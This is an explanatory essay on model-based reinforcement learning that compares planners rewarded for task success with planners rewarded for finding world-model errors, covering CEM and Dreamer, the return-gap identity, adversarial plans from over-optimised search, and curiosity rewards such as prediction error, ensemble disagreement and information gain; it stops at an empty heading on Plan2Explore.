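# Rewarding a planner for finding world-model errors, and how this changes the states it reaches

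## A planner, its world model and two things it can be rewarded for

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. The learned predictor, called a world model, takes the current state and an action and returns the next state or an encoding of it. A planner chooses actions by optimising a score over the futures that the world model predicts. Usually the score is a task reward, which measures how well a predicted future accomplishes some job, such as moving a cube to a target. It can also be an error reward, which is high where the world model is wrong, or where some estimate suggests that it is. Engineers use error rewards to collect data for improving a model, and can also use them to look for its faults before anyone relies on it. The two rewards can lead the same planner to very different parts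 of its environment, so a search for faults is much more useful for a particular task if it covers the states the agent will reach while doing that task.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. For a robot arm, the state might consist of the joint angles, the joint velocities and the positions of the objects on the table, and the actions might be torques at the joints. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

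A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon is the number of steps over which the agent acts or plans. The return is the sum of the rewards over those steps, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. For example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

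An agent is rarely given the transition function, so it fits a world model to recorded triples of state, action and next state. When the observations are camera images, many current systems first compress each image into a vector of numbers, called the latent state, and train the world model to predict the next vector instead of the next image.

### Two kinds of planner

According to *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the world model predicts the consequences of hypothetical actions, and the planner determines how candidate action sequences are generated, compared and improved. Planners differ mainly in when they do this work.

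A sampling search chooses actions each time the agent must act. The usual choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues used in their agent PlaNet (*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, 2018). CEM works as follows.

1. Draw many candidate action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
2. Run each candidate through the world model and add up the rewards that the model predicts.
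3. Keep the best few candidates and refit the Gaussian to them.
4. Go back to the first step, and after a fixed number of rounds return the mean of the Gaussian as the plan.

The amount of search varies widely. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM with 300 candidates, 30 survivors and 30 rounds, so one plan requires 9,000 imagined futures. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports one test with 300 candidates, 10 survivors and 15 rounds, and another with 120 candidates and a single round. When the search ends, the agent can execute the whole plan without using new observations, but more often it executes only the beginning, looks at the new observation and plans again, which is called model predictive control. PlaNet replans at every step.

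The alternative is to plan in advance and store the result in a policy, as Dreamer does, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) presented in *Dream to Control*. Dreamer starts imagined rollouts from states in its past experience. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the next state and reward. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and a second network estimates the rewards beyond the last one. Dreamer then adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward, leaving the world model fixed. The policy acts in the real environment only afterwards. According to Murphy, Dreamer 4, the most recent version, learns its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then improves its policy entirely in imagined rollouts.

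Both kinds have the same weakness here. They optimise hard against predictions and observe no real outcome until they act.

### Imagined states and reached states

State visitation is how often a policy reaches each state and action when it runs in the real environment. For a horizon of T steps, it is the average over those steps of the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

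d(s, a) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Running the same policy inside the world model produces a second distribution, over imagined states. The planner has access only to this second distribution. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent executes a plan without observing its state along the way. As long as the model's predictions are right, the agent passes through the states that the planner imagined. The real path leaves the imagined one at the first wrong prediction, and from then on the agent performs actions that the planner chose for states it is no longer in. In a random environment, we compare probabilities instead of single paths, but any difference still comes from model errors, because the two distributions would be the same if the model were exact everywhere the policy goes.

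Tian and colleagues measured the divergence by executing CEM's current plan in the simulator after every round of search, using published world models that they left unchanged. In one task, Wall, the agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the share of successful plans peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would end at the goal, but in the simulator it ended on the wrong side of the wall. The predicted final states did not reveal the failures either, since for all but one of the failing plans on Wall, that state was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

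They traced the cause to the published training data, where the agent's image moves two units for each unit of action but its recorded position moves only one. The model had therefore learned to underestimate changes in position by half. After they fine-tuned it on corrected positions, the same planner's success rate rose to 0.82, so most of the gap on this task came from this one error. A gap this large is unlikely on every task, because this sort of labelling fault is unusual and several of the other tasks they tried showed little or no loss. Replanning also narrows the gap. The agent solved 0.88 of the Wall problems when each search ran for only 10 rounds and it could replan once from the state it had actually reached.

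A world model has no single error rate, because its average error depends on how often each state and action is visited. Murphy therefore defines a model's loss as the expected mismatch between true and predicted next states when states and actions are drawn from a given distribution. For example, a model might be accurate in 99 per cent of states and badly wrong in the rest. It would be accurate for a policy that never enters the bad states, but nearly useless for one that spends half its time there.

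### Changing the score and nothing else

In both kinds of planner, the objective enters at only one point. CEM generates candidates, rolls them out and refits in the same way whatever the agent is supposed to achieve, and the objective only affects the score that decides which candidates survive. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) makes this explicit for planners that aim at a goal image, where CEM ranks candidates only by how close the predicted final latent state is to the goal's latent state, measured by squared distance. In Dreamer, the objective enters through the predicted rewards that guide the policy.

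A plan's score is the discounted sum of some quantity g over the imagined states and actions. Changing g from the task reward to an estimate of the model's error makes the same planner, with the same model, seek errors instead of reward. In a made-up example, CEM compares three plans for a delivery robot. The main corridor has a predicted task reward of 10 and an estimated model error of 0.1, the loading bay has 7 and 0.2, and a cluttered storeroom that the robot has hardly ever entered has 1 and 0.9. The task reward selects the corridor, while the error reward selects the storeroom, reversing the ranking. Refitting then concentrates the next round of candidates around the winner, so small differences in the first ranking grow with each round. If the model's small error in the corridor concerns a glass door, searching the storeroom will not reveal it.

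Working systems already contain both versions. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, trained a policy inside a world model on a novelty reward and later replaced that reward with a task reward, keeping the model and the training method. The CEM planner in Jing and Boularias's *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) minimises the distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty for each predicted state that looks unlike the training data, which keeps the planner near familiar states. If the goal term were removed and the penalty's sign reversed, the same code would search for unfamiliar states.

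The score matters even when the model has no errors. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner the real simulator as its model, so that every prediction was exact, and let it look five steps ahead on sixteen robot manipulation tasks. The planner scored actions by how close their imagined states came to a target. When the target was moved from five steps away to twenty, success fell from 92 to 41 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the learned model at twenty steps. A plan can therefore fail without a model error, and two planners with different scores can visit different states even if their model is perfect.

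A planner can compute a task reward on an imagined state, but it can't compute the model's true error there, because that error is the difference between the model's prediction and an outcome nobody has observed yet. An error-seeking planner that works in imagination therefore has to use a proxy, such as the disagreement among several models trained on the same experience. It also plans with the model whose errors it is looking for, so those errors may keep it from reaching the states it was aiming for.

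### Why safety researchers care

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof holds with respect to the world model, so whether it applies to the real world depends on the model being right. In their simplest illustration, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.90 if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 0.37 if ε is one in a thousand. The ε must hold along the path the policy will actually take, so a low error rate measured elsewhere is not enough. This is why developers should look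 for a model's errors before deployment, though Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can provide a guarantee, because testing relies on the assumption that test inputs resemble those of deployment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) also calls for world models that agents refine and verify as they operate, with the ability to detect and correct departures from a specification.

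### Testing a frozen model, or exploring while it learns

A search for errors can change the model or leave it fixed. Frozen-model testing keeps the model fixed throughout the search and produces a list of places where it fails, which suits a model that is about to go into service. Because the errors are never repaired, the reward for finding one stays the same however often the search revisits it. A search that only maximises this reward can return to one large error indefinitely. The tester has to add something that pushes the search toward new states.

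In exploration with retraining, the agent repeatedly fits the world model to its data, trains or runs an error-seeking planner inside the model, executes the result in the environment and adds the new experience to the data. The planner's reward changes as the model learns. Once the model has learned from a region, the estimated error there falls and the search moves elsewhere, at least for errors that more data can remove. This process produces a better model but not a list of its remaining faults.

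Retraining the world model also changes the comparison with deployment. If the model is frozen, the deployed planner will use that same model, so how often it visits each state is already fixed, even if nobody has measured it yet. After retraining, the planner may choose different plans, and these can take it into states that no reward-seeking planner would have entered with the old model.

If the task is known and a safe simulator is available, a tester can skip comparing the two planners and run the reward-seeking one to see where its plans go wrong, as Tian and colleagues did. Often this is not possible, because the developer may not know which tasks users will set, real trials may be dangerous, or failures may be too rare to appear in a practical number of runs. The tester then has to rely on a search by the error-seeking planner. What that search can establish depends on whether the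 error-seeking planner visits the states and actions that the reward-seeking planner will visit in the same environment, and does so often enough to expose the errors there.

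## Which model errors a reward-seeking planner reaches

A reward-seeking planner picks a policy based on the return its model predicts. An exact formula gives the gap between this predicted return and the true return the agent gets in the environment, and shows how much each of the model's errors contributes to the gap.

### The gap between predicted and true return

Fix a policy, and assume that the planner has the correct reward function, so that only the predicted transitions can be wrong. Let V̂(s) be the model's value function, meaning the expected discounted return from state s when the policy runs inside the world model. Now run the policy in the real environment. At step t it takes action aₜ in state sₜ, earns reward rₜ and moves to the real next state sₜ₊₁. Let ŝₜ₊₁ be the next state that the model predicts from the same sₜ and aₜ. By the definition of V̂, on average,

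V̂(sₜ) = rₜ + γV̂(ŝₜ₊₁)

Subtracting γV̂(sₜ₊₁) from both sides gives

V̂(sₜ) − γV̂(sₜ₊₁) = rₜ + γ[V̂(ŝₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)]

Multiply this by γᵗ and add it up over all steps. On the left, neighbouring terms cancel and only V̂(s₀) remains, which is the predicted return. On the right, the rewards add up to the true return. So, averaged over real runs of the policy,

predicted return − true return = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹[V̂(ŝₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)]

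Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) call this the telescoping lemma in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the version for a fixed number of steps and deterministic dynamics.

Suppose the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a closed glass door. The model's value is 10 beyond the door and 4 in front of it, the discount factor is 0.9, and half of the robot's runs reach the door at the third action. The error then adds 0.5 × 0.9³ × (10 − 4), or about 2.2, to the gap. It would add nothing if the policy never took the robot to the door.

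*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses the reverse form of the identity, which sums over the states that the policy visits inside the model and measures each error with the true value function. Both forms give the same total. The reverse form suits a planner, which has access to the imagined states, though not to the true values. The original form suits a tester who has executed the policy, and who therefore knows the real states and can look up V̂ in the model.

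### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

The identity implies that a model error affects a policy's predicted return only if the policy reaches the error and the error changes the value of the next state. If the model gets the colour of the corridor wall wrong, the predicted return will still be right, however often the robot passes that wall.

An optimistic error makes V̂ higher at the predicted next state than at the real one, which inflates the predicted return. A pessimistic error does the reverse. These effects can cancel when summed, so a policy may pass through several errors and still have an accurate predicted return.

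Whether an error is optimistic or pessimistic can also depend on the plan. The Wall model of Tian and colleagues underestimated movement by half. It therefore predicted that a plan with actions of the right size would stop short of the goal, a pessimistic error, and that a plan with oversized actions would reach it, an optimistic one. The planner chose the oversized plans.

A planner that maximises predicted return is drawn to optimistic errors, but pessimistic ones can still cost it reward. Let J be the true return and Ĵ the predicted one. The planner's chosen policy has a predicted return at least as high as that of the truly best policy, and therefore

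J(best) − J(chosen) ≤ [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)]

The last bracket is the model's optimism about the chosen policy, which we can measure by running the deployed planner. The bracket before it is the model's pessimism about the best policy, which may arise in states the deployed planner never enters. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the lift is out of order, the robot takes the long ramp every day, and its logs contain no evidence of the mistake.

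Engineers usually measure a model's error as the distance between predicted and real next states, which is only loosely related to these value differences. Luo and colleagues show that if V̂ changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gap is at most γ/(1 − γ) times L times the average distance along the policy's real path. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 99. The bound treats every unit of distance as equally harmful, but Luo and colleagues point out that a model may need to be very precise in a critical state and less so elsewhere. A one-to-one change in how the state is encoded can also change the distance without changing the value difference.

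Some planners use a penalty to guard against optimistic errors. Yu and colleagues subtract from each predicted reward a multiple of an upper bound on the model's error at that state and action. If the bound holds, the penalised return is never higher than the true return. In practice they estimate the error from the model's predicted variance, which is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. A planner with this penalty will visit different states from one without it, so a tester has to know the exact score that the deployed planner maximises.

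### How search selects overrated plans

Planners compare many candidate plans, and choosing the one with the best predicted score favours plans that the model overrates. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) writes a plan's predicted cost as its real cost plus an error, and the planner executes the candidate with the lowest sum. Suppose that all candidates are equally good and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will look about 1.5 better than it is when there are 10 candidates, about 2.5 better with 100, and about 3.2 better with 1,000.

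The harm from reaching model errors depends on their size. According to *Search or Scoring?*, if the errors are small compared with the difference between good and bad plans, a failure means the search has not tried a good plan, and a larger search helps. If they are large, the candidate with the best predicted score is usually the most overrated one, and a larger search improves little except that predicted score.

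This analysis assumes that the errors are independent of the real costs and that the pool of candidates is fixed beforehand. Under those assumptions, and with bell-shaped costs and errors, extra candidates make the chosen plan's real cost higher than predicted, on average, but do not make the choice itself worse. CEM instead draws each round's candidates from a distribution fitted to the previous round's survivors, so if those survived because of an error, the next round samples more heavily where that error is. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same tendency, in which optimisation can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the actions and predicted states in the training data.

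Gradient-based planners have a similar problem. *CriticJEPA* (2026) refined a planner's candidates with up to 90 gradient steps and executed the results. The true error at the end of the executed window fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the optimism (true error minus predicted error) rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Each gradient step combines a direction that improves the plan with one that increases the model's optimism about it. An error that shifts every candidate's score equally doesn't change their ranking, so only errors that differ between plans affect selection.

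Stronger optimisation does not always make a planner overpredict its return by more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with sampling ones on a simulated navigation task. All of them overpredicted their return by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 at 30 steps. In other cases, extra search does little to improve success. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) cut the search budget to 30 per cent on average, and in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, success was at most 2 percentage points lower than with the full budget.

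### Plans that get worse with more search

Tian and colleagues measured how often selection turns a good plan into a bad one. They used three published world models: DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder; LeWM, which learns its encoder along with its predictor; and JEPA-WM, a related design. With DINO-WM on Wall, success fell from 0.56 to 0.39 by round 30 of CEM's search, and to 0.28 when they doubled the search to 60 rounds. With LeWM, success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

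The researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall to see what the planner was basing its choices on. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20 only 44 per cent did, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on model error. This is probably because the surviving plans become similar in true quality as the search narrows, while their errors still differ.

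They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. To test a planner, they run it once on each problem and execute its current plan after every round. The planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems that its final plan fails, counting only problems that the plan from at least one round solves. They applied the test to thirteen combinations, some with CEM and some with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidates, giving more weight to those that score better.

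| Task | Planner | World model | Lost by the final plan, of those solved in some round | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
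| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

In seven combinations, the planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems it had already solved, and in the other six it lost at most 8 per cent. Four of the seven are on Wall and three are on Reacher and Cube, so Wall's mislabelled positions cannot explain the whole pattern. The test counts a problem as solved if any one of the plans succeeds, and some of these successes may be luck. Even so, on every problem where the working and failing plans could be compared, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube, the planner had replaced a working plan with a failing one that had a lower predicted cost.

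### Recognising and repairing the bad plans

Tian and colleagues found that several novelty scores, which measure how unusual a plan looks, separated failing plans from successful ones poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is a random guess, the distance from the final predicted state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, and the predicted cost scored 0.51 and 0.55. The planner has optimised the predicted future to look like an arrival at the goal, whether or not the real agent gets there. An error search that rewards unfamiliar predicted states would therefore probably miss many of the errors that mislead this planner.

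The actions were only slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the training data's range scored 0.63, and restricting actions to that range lowered the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent. On Cube, where only 3 per cent of actions were out of range, the same restriction left the rate at 16 per cent, because the model mispredicted certain sequences of ordinary actions.

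Their repair checks each plan against the states the world model predicts for it. They trained a small network to infer the sum of the actions taken between two successive latent states. It infers only the sum because these world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state. During planning, the network infers this sum from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes any mismatch with the sum of the actions it proposed. An oversized plan on Wall gets a large penalty because the predicted movement is too small for the proposed actions.

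With the penalty, final-plan success rose from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall and from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube, and the adversarial rate on Wall fell to 10 per cent. Tripling the number of candidates without the penalty raised success on Wall only to 0.45. Penalising disagreement among several predictors raised it to 0.61, so disagreement captures part of the problem. For planners with low adversarial rates, the penalty brought no significant gain, and success was sometimes lower with it, as on PushT with JEPA-WM, where success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

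The model with corrected position labels did better still on Wall, with a success rate of 0.82 and an adversarial rate of 5 per cent. The same extra training on the original labels gave a success rate of 0.42 on a subset of 50 problems. The faulty model's validation loss was normal, so its developers would not have noticed the error from its average accuracy.

### Can a model be accurate enough?

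*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by how two transition models, such as the real environment and a learned model of it, rank policies on a task. The pair of models is exploitable for a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that A has a higher return than B under one model and a lower return under the other.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning that some policy stays in the set when its action probabilities shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, every pair of models is exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. In the proof, if a small policy shift raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies just before and after the shift form an exploiting pair. If no such shift exists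 anywhere in the open region, the two returns always rise and fall together there. Because a return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the two models rank them identically.

The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted to those within any fixed margin of the best return, or to those that are nearly deterministic. For finite sets of policies, there is no general guarantee that a usable, unexploitable approximation exists.

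For a developer this is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists but not that the reversal is large or that the planner will select the wrong policy. The paper therefore adds a graded version. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if two policies swap places and the difference between them exceeds ε under both models. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. The models are not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than the safe horizon

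H(ε, δ) = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

If the developer tolerates a reversal of ε = 1, the most a single step can earn, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold, to 101 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

The proof uses a bound on how much a policy's return can differ between the two models. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives this bound, which improved on an older one that was very loose for common discount factors. If one policy's return is more than ε above another's under one model and more than ε below it under the other, then at least one of the two policies must have returns that differ by more than ε between the models. This reversal can't happen when the bound is ε or less.

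Any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models with the same δ. For example, suppose a room gives a reward of 1 per step and has two buttons, one harmless and the other with probability δ of locking the agent out for good. If the model swaps the two buttons, its largest error is only δ, but it ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and at the safe horizon their values differ by exactly ε.

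These results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions. The safe horizon can be far shorter than a particular planner needs, because δ is a maximum over all states, so a single bad prediction in a room the planner never enters can determine it. We can use the return-gap identity to exclude that room, but only if we know which states the planner visits.

### Average accuracy and control

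Developers usually train a world model to make recorded transitions as probable as possible, then use it to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the difference between these goals in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared the likelihood it gave to a dataset with the reward a CEM planner earned using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on expert data from high-reward runs, but they found no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space.

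They also attacked a cartpole model directly. A planner using the original model earned a reward of 176. They searched for changes to the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower this reward without lowering the model's likelihood on the validation data. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training does not deliberately search for such a model, but the experiment shows that two models with almost the same average accuracy can differ widely in the reward a planner earns with them.

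The return-gap identity explains this, because a mistake's effect on the gap depends on how often the policy encounters it and how much it changes the value, not on how often it occurs in the dataset.

The model also needs to be accurate near the path the planner is meant to follow, not just on it. When Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near an expert's trajectory, the planner learned cartpole from fewer examples. But performance declined when they restricted the data to points very close to that trajectory, because the planner strayed from it into states where the model was unreliable.

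*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose remedies for this mismatch. The most common approach, value equivalence, trains a model to give the right values even if it mispredicts other details of the next state. Other methods correct for differences between the training data and the states the current policy visits, or train the model and the policy towards a shared objective. The survey also cites work in which further gains in model accuracy improved performance less and less.

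### Failures that come from the score

Some plans fail although the model predicted their consequences well. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied this in model predictive control, where the agent executes only the first part of a plan before replanning. The usual score measures how close the plan's imagined final state is to the goal, but the agent replans before reaching that state. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and adding up costs along the way substantially repaired it on a broader set of tasks.

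In a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the agent first has to move away from the goal to reach it. The best objective tested that used a single latent score succeeded in 26.5 per cent of trials, while a planner that aimed at intermediate waypoints succeeded in 78.8 to 92.7 per cent. The learned representation was good enough for the task, but the single score led the agent towards the wall.

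Other experiments on similar models gave similar results. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a LeWM model that reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away, and concluded that closing this gap required no change to the model. Among three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching the distant goals. When *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the true dynamics and kept the same search budget, planning barely improved, and on one task it became worse, because the search had not generated good plans. Alrasheed and colleagues found the same when they planned with an exact simulator.

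A score learned from data can also contain errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested planners that used a reward function learned from preference labels. Searching harder with this learned reward lowered the true return on all but one task, but searching harder with a perfect scorer maintained or improved it on all but one task. The optimizer's curse thus applies to errors in the reward as well as in the predicted transitions.

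*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends keeping these causes apart, so that engineers do not blame an inaccurate model for a missing safety objective. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates them by executing 128 candidates from CEM's final round in a simulator, then using the planner's score to rank the actual outcomes instead of the predicted ones. If the top-ranked plan is now close to the best candidate, the original mistake was a prediction failure. If it is still poor, the mistake was an objective failure, which a search for errors in the world model would not have found.

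## Ways to reward a planner for model error

Since 1990, researchers have rewarded agents for finding errors in their own world models. They have mainly used four quantities as the reward: the error itself, the disagreement among several models, the information the agent expects to gain from a new observation, and the fall in error as the model learns. An agent can compute some of these for an imagined future but must act before it can compute the others, and this difference partly determines which states it reaches.

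All four rewards belong to a family that Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) call curiosity. Their paper, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compares 24 exploration rewards, including some from two other families. One family rewards visits to rarely seen states, and the other rewards the ability to bring about distinguishable outcomes. Rewards from these two families can be high where the model is already accurate, so they target errors less directly.

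### Schmidhuber's curious controllers

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes Schmidhuber's 1990 design, in which a controller chose actions and a world model predicted their effects. The controller was rewarded whenever the model's prediction was wrong. Because the model learned from each error, repeating the same actions brought less and less reward, and the controller moved on to parts of the environment that the model could not yet predict. Schmidhuber called this boredom. The controller was therefore trained to increase the same error that the model was trained to reduce.

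In that implementation, the model had an extra output unit that learned to predict the model's own error, and the controller learned actions that activated this unit. So even this early agent maximised an estimate of the error rather than the measured error itself.

In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) writes that the 1990 reward rested on the optimistic assumption that a model improves wherever its error is high. The error can stay high because the environment is random or the model is too limited to learn the pattern.

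His 1991 system therefore rewarded improvement in the world model's predictions. A separate module learned how reliable those predictions were, and the reward was the change in this estimate after each observation. He tested the system in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random actions. He compared the system only with random search, so the experiment does not show how much of this gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

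### Realised prediction error

The 1990 reward is the distance between the predicted and the true next state, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as

r = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖

The agent needs the true next state to compute the prediction error, so it must first perform the action. But a high error is always evidence of a real mismatch. The reward leads the agent back to transitions the model has predicted poorly, including random ones, such as static on a television screen, that the model can never learn to predict.

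Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to remove irrelevant surprises by changing what the model predicts. They trained an encoder φ together with a network that infers the agent's action from two successive encoded images. Leaves moving in the wind do not help to identify the action, so the encoder has no reason to represent them. A second network predicts the next encoding from the current one and the action, and the reward is

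r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the predicted encoding and η is a scaling constant. An agent with no other reward learned to cross a significant part of the first level of the video game Super Mario Bros.

An encoder that keeps only what reveals the agent's actions may also discard things that matter to a task. If a forklift crosses the delivery robot's corridor, its position is little help in inferring which way the robot turned its wheels, so the encoder might leave it out. The planner would then get no reward for errors in predicting the forklift, even though a collision would ruin the delivery.

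Keller and colleagues adapt prediction-error rewards to a planner that works in imagination. They train a separate predictor on real experience, then compare its predictions with the world model's imagined next states instead of real ones. The reward measures how far the predictor and the world model differ, so the planner gets no reward for finding an error that both make.

### Disagreement among models

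Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, borrowed an idea from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label next. One way to choose is to train several classifiers and pick the examples on which they disagree. In the same way, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained K models of the environment, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. With fₖ for the prediction of model k and f̄ for the average prediction, the reward is

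r = (1/K) Σₖ ‖fₖ(sₜ, aₜ) − f̄(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

The reward is large where the agent has little experience, because the models extrapolate differently there, and it shrinks as more experience makes their predictions converge. The planner therefore heads for states and actions where there is not yet enough data to determine the prediction.

This formula does not use the true next state, so a planner can compute disagreement before acting. It can also compute the gradient of the reward, which is how the reward changes with a small change in an action, and use it to adjust the action to increase the reward. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used such gradients to train a real robot arm to interact with objects, though only with short planning horizons.

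Rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions worked much worse, because models can disagree and still have errors of the same size. If one model predicts a cube's final position 1 cm too far to the left and another predicts it 1 cm too far to the right, the variance of their errors is zero, although their predictions are 2 cm apart.

### Expected information gain

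Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the environment. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, and let p(w) be the agent's probability distribution over them. After the agent takes action a in state s and observes s′, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

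IG(s, a, s′) = KL( p(w | s, a, s′) ‖ p(w) )

This version needs the outcome. However, the agent can average it over the outcomes that its candidate models predict, weighted by their probabilities. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, show that this average equals

u(s, a) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They call their algorithm MAX, and it approximates the agent's beliefs with an ensemble of models.

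For example, suppose the delivery robot has two equally plausible models of a storeroom door. If one predicts that the door will certainly open and the other that it certainly won't, the average prediction is 50 per cent and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Neither model predicts any noise, so the expected gain from trying the door is also 1 bit. If both models predict a 50 per cent chance that it will open, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is noise and the expected gain is zero. If one model predicts 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits.

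This reward leads the planner to choose experiments whose outcomes would rule out some of its models. MAX plans them by imagining rollouts from the agent's current state, using a randomly chosen ensemble member to predict each step. It scores each step with u and learns a policy that maximises the total. It then acts in the real environment and retrains the ensemble. For continuous states, the entropy of the average prediction has no closed form, so MAX uses a related divergence that does.

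### How Plan2Explore works

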